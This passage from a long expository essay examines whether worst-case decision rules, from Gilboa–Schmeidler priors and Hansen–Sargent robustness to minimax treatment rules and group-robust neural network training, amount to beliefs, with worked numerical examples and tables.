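Anna and Beth would also agree on every other bet on this urn, because the expected utility of any bet changes linearly with the number of black balls, and Beth's rule always gives the value at one end of Anna's range. No choice between such bets could show which woman has the wider range of opinion.

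Ghirardato and colleagues propose a way to separate a person's beliefs from her aversion to ambiguity. They say that she *unambiguously* prefers one act to another if mixing both with any third act never reverses her preference. They prove that there is a unique set of priors such that she unambiguously prefers one act to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set. Whatever her attitude to hedging, the value she gives an act is a weighted average of its worst-case and best-case expected utilities over the set. The weight on the worst case measures her aversion to ambiguity, and it may differ from act to act.

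For anyone who satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, the method gives the same set as theirs and a weight of 1 on the worst case. So it assigns both Anna and Beth a range of 15 to 45 black balls and the greatest possible aversion, which is right for Anna but wrong for Beth. If Beth had weighted the best and worst cases equally, she would have valued every bet as if exactly 30 balls were black, and the method would have found no ambiguity.

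The three economists acknowledge this limit. They assume an observer sees only choices, and accept that someone who notices ambiguity but disregards it will appear to perceive none. They also attribute every violation of independence to ambiguity, although people often violate independence even when they know all the probabilities. They suggest that readers who dislike the term "perception of ambiguity" could call the set something else.

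Marciano Siniscalchi, whose work they discuss, sets a stricter requirement. Each prior must be the only one that explains the person's choices over some convex collection of acts. In Anna's case, only two compositions of the urn would qualify. She values every bet that gains from extra black balls as if there were 15, and every bet that loses from them as if there were 45. No group of her choices singles out 30, though it is in the middle of the range she thinks possible. His requirement ties each prior more closely to behavior, but it makes the set a less complete record of her opinion.

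The set account explains why Anna need not believe any single worst case. Showing that she believes the set would require evidence other than her bets, such as what she says about the urn.

### A penalty on unlikely priors

A fixed set treats all its members as equally serious and ignores everything outside. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into macroeconomics, proposed a smoother criterion in 2001. The decision-maker has a best guess p for the probabilities and considers every alternative q, but an alternative counts for less the further it is from p. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the resulting value of an act as

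the minimum over q of E_q[u] + θ KL(q‖p),

where E_q[u] is the expected utility under q. The *relative entropy* KL(q‖p) is the average, under q, of log(q/p). It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The number θ measures how far the decision-maker trusts her best guess. If θ is very large, she practically maximizes expected utility under p.

This minimum has an exact formula. Let Z be the average of exp(−u/θ) under p, and let t be the distribution that gives each state the probability

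t = p × exp(−u/θ) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives u/θ = log p − log t − log Z. Substituting this for the utility in the criterion makes the terms in log p cancel and leaves

θ KL(q‖t) − θ log Z.

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest, at zero, when q equals t. The minimum is therefore −θ log Z, or

−θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)],

and t is the worst-case distribution. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, call the change from p to t *exponential tilting*, because it shifts probability toward states with low utility.

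Suppose an investment fails with probability 0.1, failure has a utility of 0, success has a utility of 1, and θ is 0.5. The tilted weights are 0.1 for failure and 0.9 × exp(−2), or about 0.122, for success. The tilted probability of failure is therefore 0.1/0.222, or about 0.45. The table gives results for larger utilities of success.

| Utility of success | Tilted probability of failure | Value to the cautious investor | Expected utility under p |
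|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.753 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.075 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 1.150 | 3.6 |

Doubling the stakes raises the probability of failure from 0.45 to 0.86, although the investor has learned nothing about the investment.

### The same choices from a dislike of risk

The formula −θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)] uses only p. Since it falls as the average of exp(−u/θ) rises, an investor who ranks acts by it also ranks them by the average, under p, of

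−exp(−u/θ).

This is ordinary expected utility with a more curved utility function. The investor still gives failure a probability of 0.1, but a bigger success adds little to her utility. With θ at 0.5, the new utility is −1 for failure and about −0.135 for a success worth 1, and doubling the success raises it only to about −0.018.

This account meets the requirement that a belief stay the same when only the stakes change. It also fits her choices better than the tilted probability does. She would decline a sure utility of 0.6 in place of the investment, because the investment is worth 0.753 to her. An investor who really believed that failure had a probability of 0.45, and whose utility was not curved, would value the investment at 0.55 and take the sure 0.6.

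But the curvature is extreme. The investment is worth at most −0.5 × log 0.1, or about 1.151, to her, however much a success is worth. She would take a sure utility of 1.2 over a 90 percent chance of an enormous benefit. Her choices are the same if we describe her as pessimistic, so that description does not make them more reasonable.

### When choices can distinguish the two accounts

Strzalecki asks what an observer would have to see to tell this investor from an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If all her bets depend on events with no stated odds, the observer cannot tell the two apart, because her choices fit expected utility perfectly, with p as her prior and the curved utility as her taste.

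Suppose one urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which color they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known proportion. A curved utility for money does not by itself explain this preference, because by symmetry someone who had only that would give red a probability of 1/2 in both urns and would not care which one she used.

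A decision-maker who follows Hansen and Sargent's criterion does care. Let winning have a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0. The known urn is worth 0.5 to her, since no choice of q can change its odds. With θ at 0.5, the unknown urn is worth

−0.5 × log(0.5 + 0.5 × exp(−2)), or about 0.28.

She would exchange a bet on the unknown urn for a known 28 percent chance of the same prize. Strzalecki points out that an experimenter could measure both parts of her attitude by finding the sure amounts she would accept in place of bets. The amount for the known urn shows how curved her utility for money is, and the amount for the unknown urn then gives θ.

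So the dislike of risk has to apply more strongly to unknown odds than to known ones. With that addition, a single prior can also explain Ellsberg's first urn. Suppose someone thinks the urn is equally likely to contain 0 or 60 black balls. She averages over the draw of the ball in the ordinary way and applies the extra curvature only to her uncertainty about the urn. With θ at 0.5, a bet on black is worth 0.23 to her and a bet on red 0.33, while red or yellow is worth 0.56 and black or yellow 0.67. She therefore prefers red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow, as people usually do. Ellsberg's example rules out a single prior only for people who treat known and unknown odds alike.

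The main theorem in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* shows how narrowly this equivalence applies. Strzalecki considers a broad family of preferences in which the decision-maker may penalize alternative priors in almost any way. The family includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's fixed set of priors, where the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. If the decision-maker also obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, and at least three separate events matter to her, the penalty must be relative entropy. Her best guess p is then unique, and so is θ once the scale of utility is fixed.

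If a person takes the worst case over a range of priors, her choices cannot be redescribed as coming from one prior and a curved utility, because some of them will violate the sure-thing principle. If she instead uses a relative-entropy penalty, both descriptions rank every act the same way. Comparing her bets at known and unknown odds can then show that she is wary of an urn with unknown odds, but no bet could show whether she fears the worst about it or just dislikes that kind of uncertainty.

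### Infinite aversion to risk

Ordinary worst-case training has no penalty, so the exact equivalence does not cover it. Adam (2002), in *On the Relation between Robust and Bayesian Decision Making*, obtains it as a limiting case of Bayesian decision making. He considers a Bayesian who minimizes the average of exp(kL), where L is the loss. As k grows, large losses dominate the average and her aversion to risk rises without bound. Adam proves that her decision approaches the worst-case decision if there are finitely many states, the losses are smooth and strictly convex, and the feasible decisions form a compact convex set. Her prior can be any that gives every state some probability.

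One of his examples is a central bank that wants inflation of 2 percent. A policy of strength x will produce inflation of either x or 3x percent, and the loss is the square of the distance from the target. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss is x = 1, which misses the target by 1 point in both cases. A Bayesian who thinks the two cases equally likely chooses x = 0.8, which misses by 1.2 points in one case and 0.4 in the other. As k increases, her choice moves from 0.8 toward 1.

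The two-group example behaves the same way. A trainer minimizes the average of exp(k × risk) over the groups, weighting group B by its share of the data. The result depends on both k and that share.

| Share of group B | Output at k = 1 | Output at k = 10 | Output at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The share matters a great deal at k = 1 but hardly at all at k = 100, and in the limit every positive share leads to 0.6. Adam concludes that to want robustness is to choose an objective under which the prior stops mattering. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that worst-case training is a choice of prior. On his account, the trainer has chosen a loss function and could hold any opinion about how common group B is.

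But the curvature has to apply to the right quantity. Adam shows that someone who exponentiates the loss in each period separately may never approach the worst-case plan, because a very large loss in one period can dominate even if it belongs to a state that is less bad overall. She has to add up each state's losses over time first. Likewise, the trainer must average the errors within a group before she exponentiates. Exponentiating the error on each example would protect the worst examples but might not help the worst group.

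The prior also still has some influence in the limit. If the trainer gives group B a share of zero, her output stays at 0 no matter how large k is. Sims's complaint about dangers that nobody included in the calculation therefore applies to this account too.

Infinite aversion to risk is also hard to attribute to anyone as a settled preference, because it would mean refusing even the smallest rise in the largest risk, whatever the improvement elsewhere. A trainer might accept that rule for two groups of patients, but she would then be expressing a view about fairness between people who all exist, and she may have no particular dislike of risk in her own affairs.

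### Behaving as though Bayesian

*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) shows that the same concern about a faulty model can take three mathematical forms. The decision-maker can be more averse to risk, slant her expectations away from her best guess, or face a set of models and an imaginary opponent who picks among them.

In the two-group example with θ = 0.5, all three forms produce the same model, with an output of about 0.28. One trainer uses the true share of 10 percent and minimizes the average of exp(2 × risk). Another minimizes the ordinary average loss but gives group B a weight of 0.28. A third considers every possible weight and minimizes the worst case of the weighted loss minus a penalty for the weight's distance from 0.1.

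The trainer who uses 0.28 supplies a distribution for which the robust rule is Bayes-optimal. Hansen and colleagues call this a *Bayesian interpretation* of the rule, and they find it by swapping the order of play so that the opponent commits first.

The swap can fail, as it did for the walker who could only wait or take a path. If the cautious investor must choose between the whole investment and a sure 0.6, she takes the investment, and the tilted probability of failure is then 0.45. A Bayesian with that probability would take the sure 0.6. If the investor can divide her money between the two, and utility is proportional to money, she puts about 90 percent into the investment. The tilted probability then falls to 0.4, which makes the two options equally good on average, so her choice has a Bayesian interpretation again.

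Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, apply the idea to plans over many periods. When rewards are quadratic and dynamics are linear, the decision-maker can work in two stages. He first finds the best plan for a known future, exactly as he would if he trusted his model. He then replaces the unknown future with a forecast from a distorted model and acts "as though he were a Bayesian" who believed that forecast. But the paper also describes him as keeping a set of models and refusing to reduce it to one by assigning probabilities. He distorts the forecast on purpose, and his fear of error only makes him *appear* to have irrational expectations.

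In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent compare this with a view they trace to Good. On that view, the worst-case prior is a proposed prior, and the decision-maker should judge it by whether she finds it plausible. Hansen and Sargent agree that it deserves inspection, and it can also show that the robust rule is admissible. But they regard it as "a device to implement robustness" and say that nobody has to hold it with full confidence. They add that it depends on the utility function and on the constraints of the problem. This dependence is also the main evidence for the by-product view.

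In their example, patience can explain a consumer's saving as well as caution can. A consumer who distrusts her forecast of future income saves more than one who trusts it. A more patient consumer also saves more, and patience is measured by the *discount factor*, the weight she gives the next period relative to the current one. In a calculation based on American data since the Second World War, a distrustful consumer with a discount factor of 0.9971 spends and saves exactly the same amounts as one who trusts the forecast completely and has a discount factor of 0.9995. An observer with only their bank records could not tell which consumer was cautious and which was patient. He would have to ask what each would pay for a risky asset, because the two value uncertain future payoffs differently.

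## Whether the prior behaves like a belief once data arrive

Someone who thinks a drug probably works should become less confident in it after seeing it fail in a large trial. Beliefs are useful because they respond to evidence and then guide decisions. We can test the least favorable prior by the same standard. A statistician who believed it would update it on the data and act on the result, and her updated opinion should make sense to anyone who had seen the same data.

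### Why updating always supports the plan

A minimax rule is a plan that specifies in advance what to do after every possible result. A way of choosing plans is *dynamically consistent* if the planner still wants to follow her plan after seeing the result. Bayesian planning has this property. It is harder to ask whether minimax planning does, because the minimax criterion ranks whole plans and doesn't define what the planner should prefer after a particular result.

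Lim and Park fill the gap by updating the least favorable prior. They prove that the action prescribed by the minimax plan then minimizes expected loss under the updated prior after any result, except results with zero probability under the original prior. The minimax plan is Bayes-optimal for the least favorable prior, so no other plan has a lower average risk under that prior. This average risk is the expected loss after each possible result, averaged over the results. If another action did better after some of those results, the planner could switch to it after those results alone and lower the average risk, which would contradict the plan's optimality.

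This argument would work for any prior and any plan that is a best response to it, so it adds little to the fact that the two form a saddle point. A Bayesian starts with a prior and uses it for every decision, whereas the minimax planner's prior comes from a single problem. Lim and Park stress that it depends on the criterion and on the class of rules the planner may choose from. They say the updated prior need not represent anyone's beliefs, and they use it as a diagnostic. When a minimax rule prescribes something odd, the updated prior shows what a person would have to believe to defend it.

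### A trial of 1,100 patients

Their main example is a rule that the economist Jörg Stoye derived in 2009. A planner must choose between two treatments, each of which either succeeds or fails. A fair coin assigns each patient in the trial to a treatment. The planner's regret is the difference between the two success rates if she picks the worse treatment, and she wants to minimize the largest regret she could face.

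Stoye's rule amounts to a majority vote between the two treatments. A patient who succeeds on treatment 1 or fails on treatment 0 counts as a vote for treatment 1, and every other patient counts as a vote for treatment 0.

| | Patients | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 1,000 | 550 | 450 |
| Treatment 1 | 100 | 99 | 1 |

Treatment 1 gets 99 + 450 = 549 votes and treatment 0 gets 550 + 1 = 551. The rule therefore picks treatment 0, even though treatment 0 succeeded in 55 percent of patients and treatment 1 in 99 percent.

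A least favorable prior could justify this choice, but such a prior can put weight only on states where the rule's regret is greatest. Before the trial, each patient has a chance of 1/2 + (difference in success rates)/2 of voting for treatment 1, so the chance of a wrong majority, and therefore the regret, depends only on the size of the difference. Regret is low when the difference is small, because choosing the worse treatment then does little harm, and when the difference is large, because the majority is then rarely wrong. With 1,100 patients, regret is greatest at a difference of about 0.023. Every least favorable prior therefore assigns probability 1 to the success rates differing by about 0.023.

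The difference in the data is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019. Updating cannot bring the prior closer to this value, because updating never gives probability to a state that had none.

Stoye's least favorable prior gives equal probability to two states, one in which treatment 0 succeeds 51.1 percent of the time and treatment 1 succeeds 48.9 percent, and one with these rates reversed. After the trial, treatment 0 is two votes ahead, so the odds that it is the better treatment are (0.511/0.489)², or about 1.09. Someone who believed the prior would see the 99 successes in 100 and be 52 percent confident that treatment 0 was better. She would have to attribute those successes to a chance event with a probability of less than one in a trillion trillion.

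A defender of the rule can fairly object to the example because Stoye's rule is for trials in which a fair coin assigns the patients, and a fair coin would practically never send 1,000 of them to one treatment and 100 to the other. Lim and Park therefore also look at real data, from an experiment with 500 Saudi men that Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues published in 2020. Half of the men learned how many others supported women working outside the home, and the researchers recorded which men then signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 others. A conventional one-sided test favors giving the information, with a p-value of 0.041, but the vote under Stoye's rule is 22 to 24 against giving it.

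Lim and Park find 18 subgroups in which the minimax rule withholds the information although such a test would provide it, but 16 of these pass only at the looser 10 percent level. They also searched many overlapping subgroups, so some low p-values would be expected by chance. The belief behind the rule is also much less strange here. For the subgroup of 46 men, a least favorable prior puts all its probability on a difference of about 11 percentage points. The observed difference is 17 points with a standard error of about 10, so the data hardly contradict that prior. The rule can disagree with ordinary judgment in practice, but a belief as absurd as the one in the 1,100-patient example arises only with groups of very unequal size or a very large effect.

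### The right treatment for the wrong reason

The odd choice in the example comes from how Stoye's problem treats the assignment of patients, and a different model of the same trial avoids it. Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, assumes that the estimated success rates are normally distributed around the true ones. With two treatments, the minimax-regret rule is then to pick the one with the higher observed rate, which is treatment 1 in the example, even if one estimate is much more precise than the other.

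The matching prior is still a poor belief. As in the earlier treatment example, the regret of this rule is greatest when the true difference is about 0.75 standard errors, which is 0.014 here. Someone who believed a least favorable prior would now be practically certain that treatment 1 was better, but by only 1.4 percentage points. She would choose correctly between the two treatments. But if treatment 1 had side effects worth accepting for a gain of 40 points but not for 5, she would wrongly reject it. An ordinary belief about the treatment would help with both decisions.

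Lim and Park's other example concerns a policy that researchers have studied in two places but that would be introduced in a third. The effect in the first place may differ from the effect in the target population by up to 2, and the effect in the second by up to 1. Both estimates have a standard error of 1. The minimax-regret rule ignores the first study and adopts the policy if the second estimate is at least zero. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, the rule rejects the policy, although a cautious lower bound on the target effect from the first study alone, 5 − 1.96 − 2, is above 1. Under every least favorable prior, the effect in the first place is at most about 3.1, so someone who held such a prior would have to treat the estimate of 5 as an error of nearly two standard errors. An error that large is unlikely but far from impossible, so this belief is easier to defend than the one about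 the 1,100 patients.

### Paying for a second study

*When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) uses the same kind of updating but reaches a more favorable conclusion. A researcher with one estimate of a policy's effect can recommend the policy, reject it, or pay for a second study and then decide. Her regret includes the price of the study. The minimax rule is to decide at once if the estimate is far enough from zero, and otherwise to buy the second study. The paper uses this rule to calculate the price at which a second study would just be worth buying, which researchers could report with their results.

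Epanomeritakis and Viviano note that the minimax rule is Bayes-optimal under every least favorable prior, and that it remains optimal at every stage the researcher can reach if she updates such a prior as the data come in. This result and Lim and Park's verdict rest on the same fact about best responses, though they may sound opposed. Lim and Park agree that the rule never contradicts its own updated prior, but add that nobody may be able to defend that prior once the data are in. Epanomeritakis and Viviano describe the prior as Nature's best strategy in the game, not as a belief, and say that a rule the researcher commits to in advance need not be dynamically consistent.

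Their setting also gives a new example of how the prior depends on the problem. Suppose the second study would be large enough to settle the question. The table follows from their formula for the minimax rule and gives every quantity in units of the first study's standard error.

| Price of the second study | Distance from zero at which she decides at once | Effects in a least favorable prior |
|---|---|---|
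| 0.07 | 1.96 | +0.26 and −0.26 |
| 0.12 | 1.0 | +0.39 and −0.39 |
| 0.38 or more | 0 | +0.75 and −0.75 |

At a price of 0.07, the rule reproduces the conventional 5 percent significance test. If the price rises to 0.12, someone who held the prior as a belief would have to think the policy's effect, whether good or bad, was 50 percent larger, even though the price of a study is no evidence about the policy.

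The theorem about later stages assumes that the price stays fixed. Suppose the laboratory raises its price after the researcher has seen the first estimate. If her prior were a belief about the policy, she could keep her updated opinion and reconsider only whether the study was still worth buying. But the old least favorable prior no longer supports the minimax rule at the new price, and she never held the new prior as an opinion. As with the planned number of coin tosses, she would have to change her opinion about the policy for a reason unrelated to it.

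### Updating every prior at once

If no single prior works as a belief, perhaps a set of priors does, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's account. The natural way to update a set is to update each member. Ordinary minimax corresponds to the set of all priors, and Lim and Park point out that updating this set changes nothing if the data are possible in every state.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time, and three tosses all land heads. Three heads are 729 times as likely with the first bias as with the second, so a prior probability of 1/730 for the first bias becomes 1/2. Smaller priors give smaller updated probabilities and larger priors give larger ones, so every probability between 0 and 1 is the result of updating some prior. Priors of exactly 0 and 1 do not change. The set of all possible priors is therefore the same after three heads as before,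 and it would be the same after three thousand. Having a state that makes the data impossible does not solve this problem, because a prior that gives that state probability 1 cannot be updated at all.

A minimax statistician who plans a hundred tosses of a coin does use the results, so her plan can't come from updating this set. The difficulty is less severe for someone with a narrower range. The trainer who thought group B might supply anything from 5 to 30 percent of cases could learn from a case with a feature twice as common in B as in A. Her probability that this case belongs to B would rise to between about 10 and 46 percent, though that range is wider than the original.

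*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2008) shows how badly such widening can work with worst-case choice. In a version of the paper's example, a forecaster knows that it rains on two thirds of days. She can look at a dial that reads high or low, but she knows nothing about how it relates to rain. She loses 1 if her prediction is wrong.

If she makes a plan before looking, the minimax plan is to predict rain whatever the dial reads, which is wrong a third of the time. If she instead looks, sees "high" and updates every distribution she considered possible, her probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1, because the dial might read high only on dry days or only on wet ones. Her minimax choice is then to toss a coin, with an expected loss of 1/2, and it would be the same if the dial had read "low". So she knows before she looks that she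 will abandon her plan and, by the standard she started with, do worse.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by describing two games against a bookie who chooses the distribution. In the game that matches the advance plan, he chooses before the dial is read. He can make either "high" or "low" mean a dry day, but not both, because it must rain two thirds of the time. In the game that matches the later choice, he chooses after the reading, so he can make whichever reading appears mean a dry day. The forecaster seems to change her mind because she has switched to a game with a better-informed opponent. This explains the arithmetic, but in most applications there is no bookie, and she still has to decide which opponent to guard against.

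They also give a general condition for ignoring information. Some minimax plan ignores the dial if, for every overall chance of rain that the forecaster considers possible, her set includes a distribution with that chance in which the dial is unrelated to rain. A person who knows very little about a source of evidence will often meet this condition, so some minimax plan will ignore the source as if it were worthless.

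This does not always produce a bad belief. A forecaster who ignores the dial and announces a 2/3 chance of rain every day is calibrated however the dial works, because it rains on two thirds of days. Grünwald and Halpern also point out that a minimax plan always amounts to updating one special distribution, but that this distribution depends on the loss. In the example, it can be any distribution in which rain is at least 50% likely after either reading. The forecaster has no evidence that the dial works this way, and she only needs to know the overall chance of rain to predict rain every day.

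### Worst cases about facts that stay hidden

A decision-maker could try to avoid such reversals by working out the worst case again at each date, allowing for what she will do later. In *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, Hansen and Sargent (2005) develop this approach for someone who never observes the state directly. For example, a central banker might receive data every quarter but never learn which of two models of the economy is true.

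Hansen and Sargent's decision-maker uses a model she does not fully trust. At each date, an imaginary opponent may distort the probabilities of the next signal and of the hidden state, subject to a penalty for moving far from the model. Her decisions are consistent over time, but the worst-case beliefs about the hidden state generally are not, because tomorrow's may differ from what she would get by updating today's. Hansen and Sargent attribute this conflict to the difference between choosing an action, which requires looking ahead to what is still at stake, and estimating the hidden state, which requires looking back at past signals.

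A small example shows the effect. A landlord thinks that a flat is as likely as not to have a hidden leak. A leak would do damage worth 1 unit of utility in each of the next two months, and she will see none of it until the tenants leave. With the penalty formula from the previous section and θ = 1, her worst-case probability of a leak is

exp(2) / (1 + exp(2)), or about 0.88.

A month later she has learned nothing new, but only one month of possible damage remains. The same formula now gives exp(1) / (1 + exp(1)), or about 0.73. The probability of a leak has fallen because a leak could now do less damage.

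If the opponent had to choose one distorted model at the start and keep to it, the figure would stay at 0.88. The decision-maker's beliefs would then be consistent by construction. But when she discounts the future, her concern about the model fades, and she ends up acting as if she trusted it.

Hansen and Sargent don't find the inconsistency very troubling, because it affects only the hidden state. The central banker can act only on the signals, and her worst-case probabilities for those are consistent over time. But the hidden state matters most for the question of belief, since she would be referring to it if she said which model she believed. Throughout the calculation, she also keeps a separate set of probabilities for the hidden state, which record what she has learned from the signals. She updates these by Bayes' rule under the model she distrusts, and recomputes the worst-case probabilities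 from them at each date.

### Judging afresh or keeping to the plan

Lim and Park propose a different remedy for planners who will reconsider once they have seen the data. The planner first assigns her own probabilities to the study's possible results. For each result, she chooses a set of states to guard against, such as a confidence region around the estimate, and takes the worst case within that set. Her ranking of actions after one result then never depends on what she would have done after another. Using this method, she picks treatment 1 in the 1,100-patient trial and adopts the policy in the example with two studies.

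This method does not use a least favorable prior over all the states. The planner can form her confidence region without updating a prior, and the region can shift with the data. Her worst case, as judged before the data arrive, may be larger than the smallest achievable, though Lim and Park note that picking the treatment with the higher observed success rate comes close to that minimum in large trials.

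Other planners have good reasons not to reconsider. Epanomeritakis and Viviano assume that the researcher commits to her rule before the data arrive, as regulators do when they publish standards for approval and as scientists do when they register an analysis in advance. A minimax rule's guarantee is an average over all possible trial results, so it holds only if the planner follows the rule after unwelcome results too. If a regulator applies a different rule from the one it published, companies that relied on the published rule can also complain. On this view, the planner must justify the rule when she adopts it but need not explain what she believes after each trial.

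The defence is sound, but it gives weak support to the most embarrassing prescriptions. The probability that a fair coin would split 1,100 patients as unevenly as 1,000 to 100 is below one in 10¹⁸⁰. Adding an exception for such splits to the regulator's rule would have raised the rule's largest regret by less than that probability. Lopsided trials have almost no effect on the guarantee, so the guarantee is a poor reason to insist on treatment 0 when one occurs. For ordinary splits, such as the 30 and 16 men in the Saudi subgroup, an exception could make a real difference to the guarantee, so the case for keeping to the rule is stronger.

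The defence also depends on the regulator not claiming to believe the prior. A regulator bound by Stoye's rule can approve treatment 0 and say openly that she thinks treatment 1 is far better. If she believed the least favorable prior, she would have to tell patients that treatment 0 was probably better.

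## What worst-case training leaves in a trained network

A regulator can apply a minimax rule and say that she disagrees with the prior behind it. But a trained neural network computes any probabilities it outputs from the same parameters that worst-case training adjusted, so the least favorable prior might affect those outputs even if nobody ever believed it. Whether it does depends mostly on how closely the network fits its training data.

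### Where the group weights go

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues shifts weight toward groups with high loss as it trains the network. For each training example, it multiplies the weight of the example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, then rescales the group weights and adjusts the network's parameters.

A simplified version for the two-group example uses each group's risk in place of the loss on single examples. Suppose the output starts at 0.1, the weight on group B starts at 0.5, and η is 0.5. B's risk is 1 higher than A's, so the weight rises to 0.62. The trainer then moves the output a fifth of the way toward the weight, to 0.20. B's risk stays higher until the output passes 0.6, when the weight is about 0.83. Then A's risk is higher, so the weight falls, and after a few smaller swings the output and the weight both settle at 0.6.

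When training ends, the engineer saves the network's parameters and discards the group weights. The deployed network does not receive group labels either. The same holds for newer methods, such as the one in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026). *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* treats every possible set of group weights as a mixture of groups that the network might encounter in use. Training searches for the mixture on which the network does worst, rather than predicting the one it will encounter.

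The weights also depend on things unrelated to how common a group is. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which describes a related method, recommends turning on the robust weights only after an initial phase of ordinary fine-tuning. Before that, some groups have high losses only because the network has not yet learned useful features.

Sagawa and colleagues sometimes add a term C/√n to a group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tune. They do this because a good fit to a small group often fails to carry over to new data. In one network trained on the bird photographs, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Adding the term raised accuracy in the worst group from 84.6 to 90.5 percent.

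With C = 1 and 1,000 training cases, the same term would move the output in the two-group example from 0.6 to 0.63 if B supplied 10 percent of the cases, and to 0.74 if B supplied 1 percent. The matching prior now depends on the group shares, but it gives more weight to the rarer group, whereas a belief about frequency would give it less.

### A compromise that no weights would select

The theorem that a worst-case model also minimizes average loss under some distribution assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, and a network's loss is not. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample for the non-convex case, with one parameter and two equally common training examples. The parameter value that minimizes the larger of the two losses brings it down to 0.6. Minimizing any weighted average of the losses instead leads to one of two other values, where the larger loss is 1.

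Under some regularity conditions, there are weights for which the weighted loss is flat at the worst-case setting. But that point may be a local maximum, in which case minimizing the weighted loss would move the network away from it.

The researchers also compared worst-case training with a fixed prior that weights every group equally. Besides the bird photographs, they used celebrity photographs, in which blond men are rare, and sentence pairs, for which the network must judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the percentage accuracy in the worst group.

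| Data | Average loss | Equal group weights | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Celebrities | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal weights come close to worst-case training on the photographs but do slightly worse than ordinary training on the sentences. Some other fixed weights might have done better.

Guarantees for models with nonconvex losses are still limited. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) analyzes worst-case training for a single artificial neuron and leaves the pretraining of language models to future work.

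The lack of convexity may matter less for a very flexible network, because log loss and squared error are convex in the network's outputs, if not in its parameters. If a network can produce almost any output for any input, then for any two settings of its parameters there is a third whose outputs lie about halfway between theirs. That is nearly enough for a matching prior to exist. But such a network can often fit all its training data, and then too many priors match.

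### Networks that fit every group

If a network has zero loss on every training example, its weighted loss is zero for any weighting of the groups. The network is therefore optimal under every prior over the groups, so nobody could infer from the network which weighting was used in training.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how much fixed weights matter. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small images of each, using 17 weightings from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they found no clear relation between the weights and that number.

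The networks also tended to agree on the labels of individual images. For each weighting, the researchers took a majority vote over nine networks with different random starting points, and on average 82 percent of the weightings agreed on a test image's label. Networks with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78 percent of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a vote of nine networks varies less than a single network's label, but they suggest that extreme weights had little lasting effect.

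A model with one input x and a score of ax + b shows why the weights fade. Suppose the training data consist of a positive example at x = 1, with weight W, and a negative example at x = −1, with weight 1. Once the model classifies both correctly, it can always lower its log loss by increasing a, so training keeps increasing it. For large a, the best b is half the logarithm of W, which puts the boundary between the classes at

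x = −log(W) / (2a).

With W = 256, the boundary is at −0.28 when a is 10 and at −0.03 when a is 100. As a grows, the boundary approaches the midpoint between the two examples, whatever the weight. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally analyze how the weight's effect fades in deep networks and extend the analysis to weights that are optimized during training.

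Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class changed the networks' predictions, and that weighting the remaining examples to compensate did not undo the change. In theory, halving the number of examples in a class changes the prior in the same way as halving their weight. The two have different effects on a network that fits all its data, because removing examples changes where the decision boundary can go.

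The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Engineers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data. When Byrd and Lipton trained it to recognize paraphrases, its predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to stabilize. Someone who follows the usual practice would therefore stop while the weights still affect the predictions. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats the experiment on images from the same collection and also finds an early effect that later disappears.

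### Penalties and early stopping

Engineers can prevent a perfect fit by stopping training early or by adding an *L2 penalty*, which increases the loss when parameters are large. Sagawa and colleagues tried both. The table shows worst-group test accuracy (%) without the adjustment for group size.

| Training | Data | Average loss | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | Birds | 60.0 | 76.9 |
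| | Celebrities | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | Sentence pairs | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Birds | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | Celebrities | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Birds | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| | Celebrities | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | Sentence pairs | 66.0 | 77.7 |

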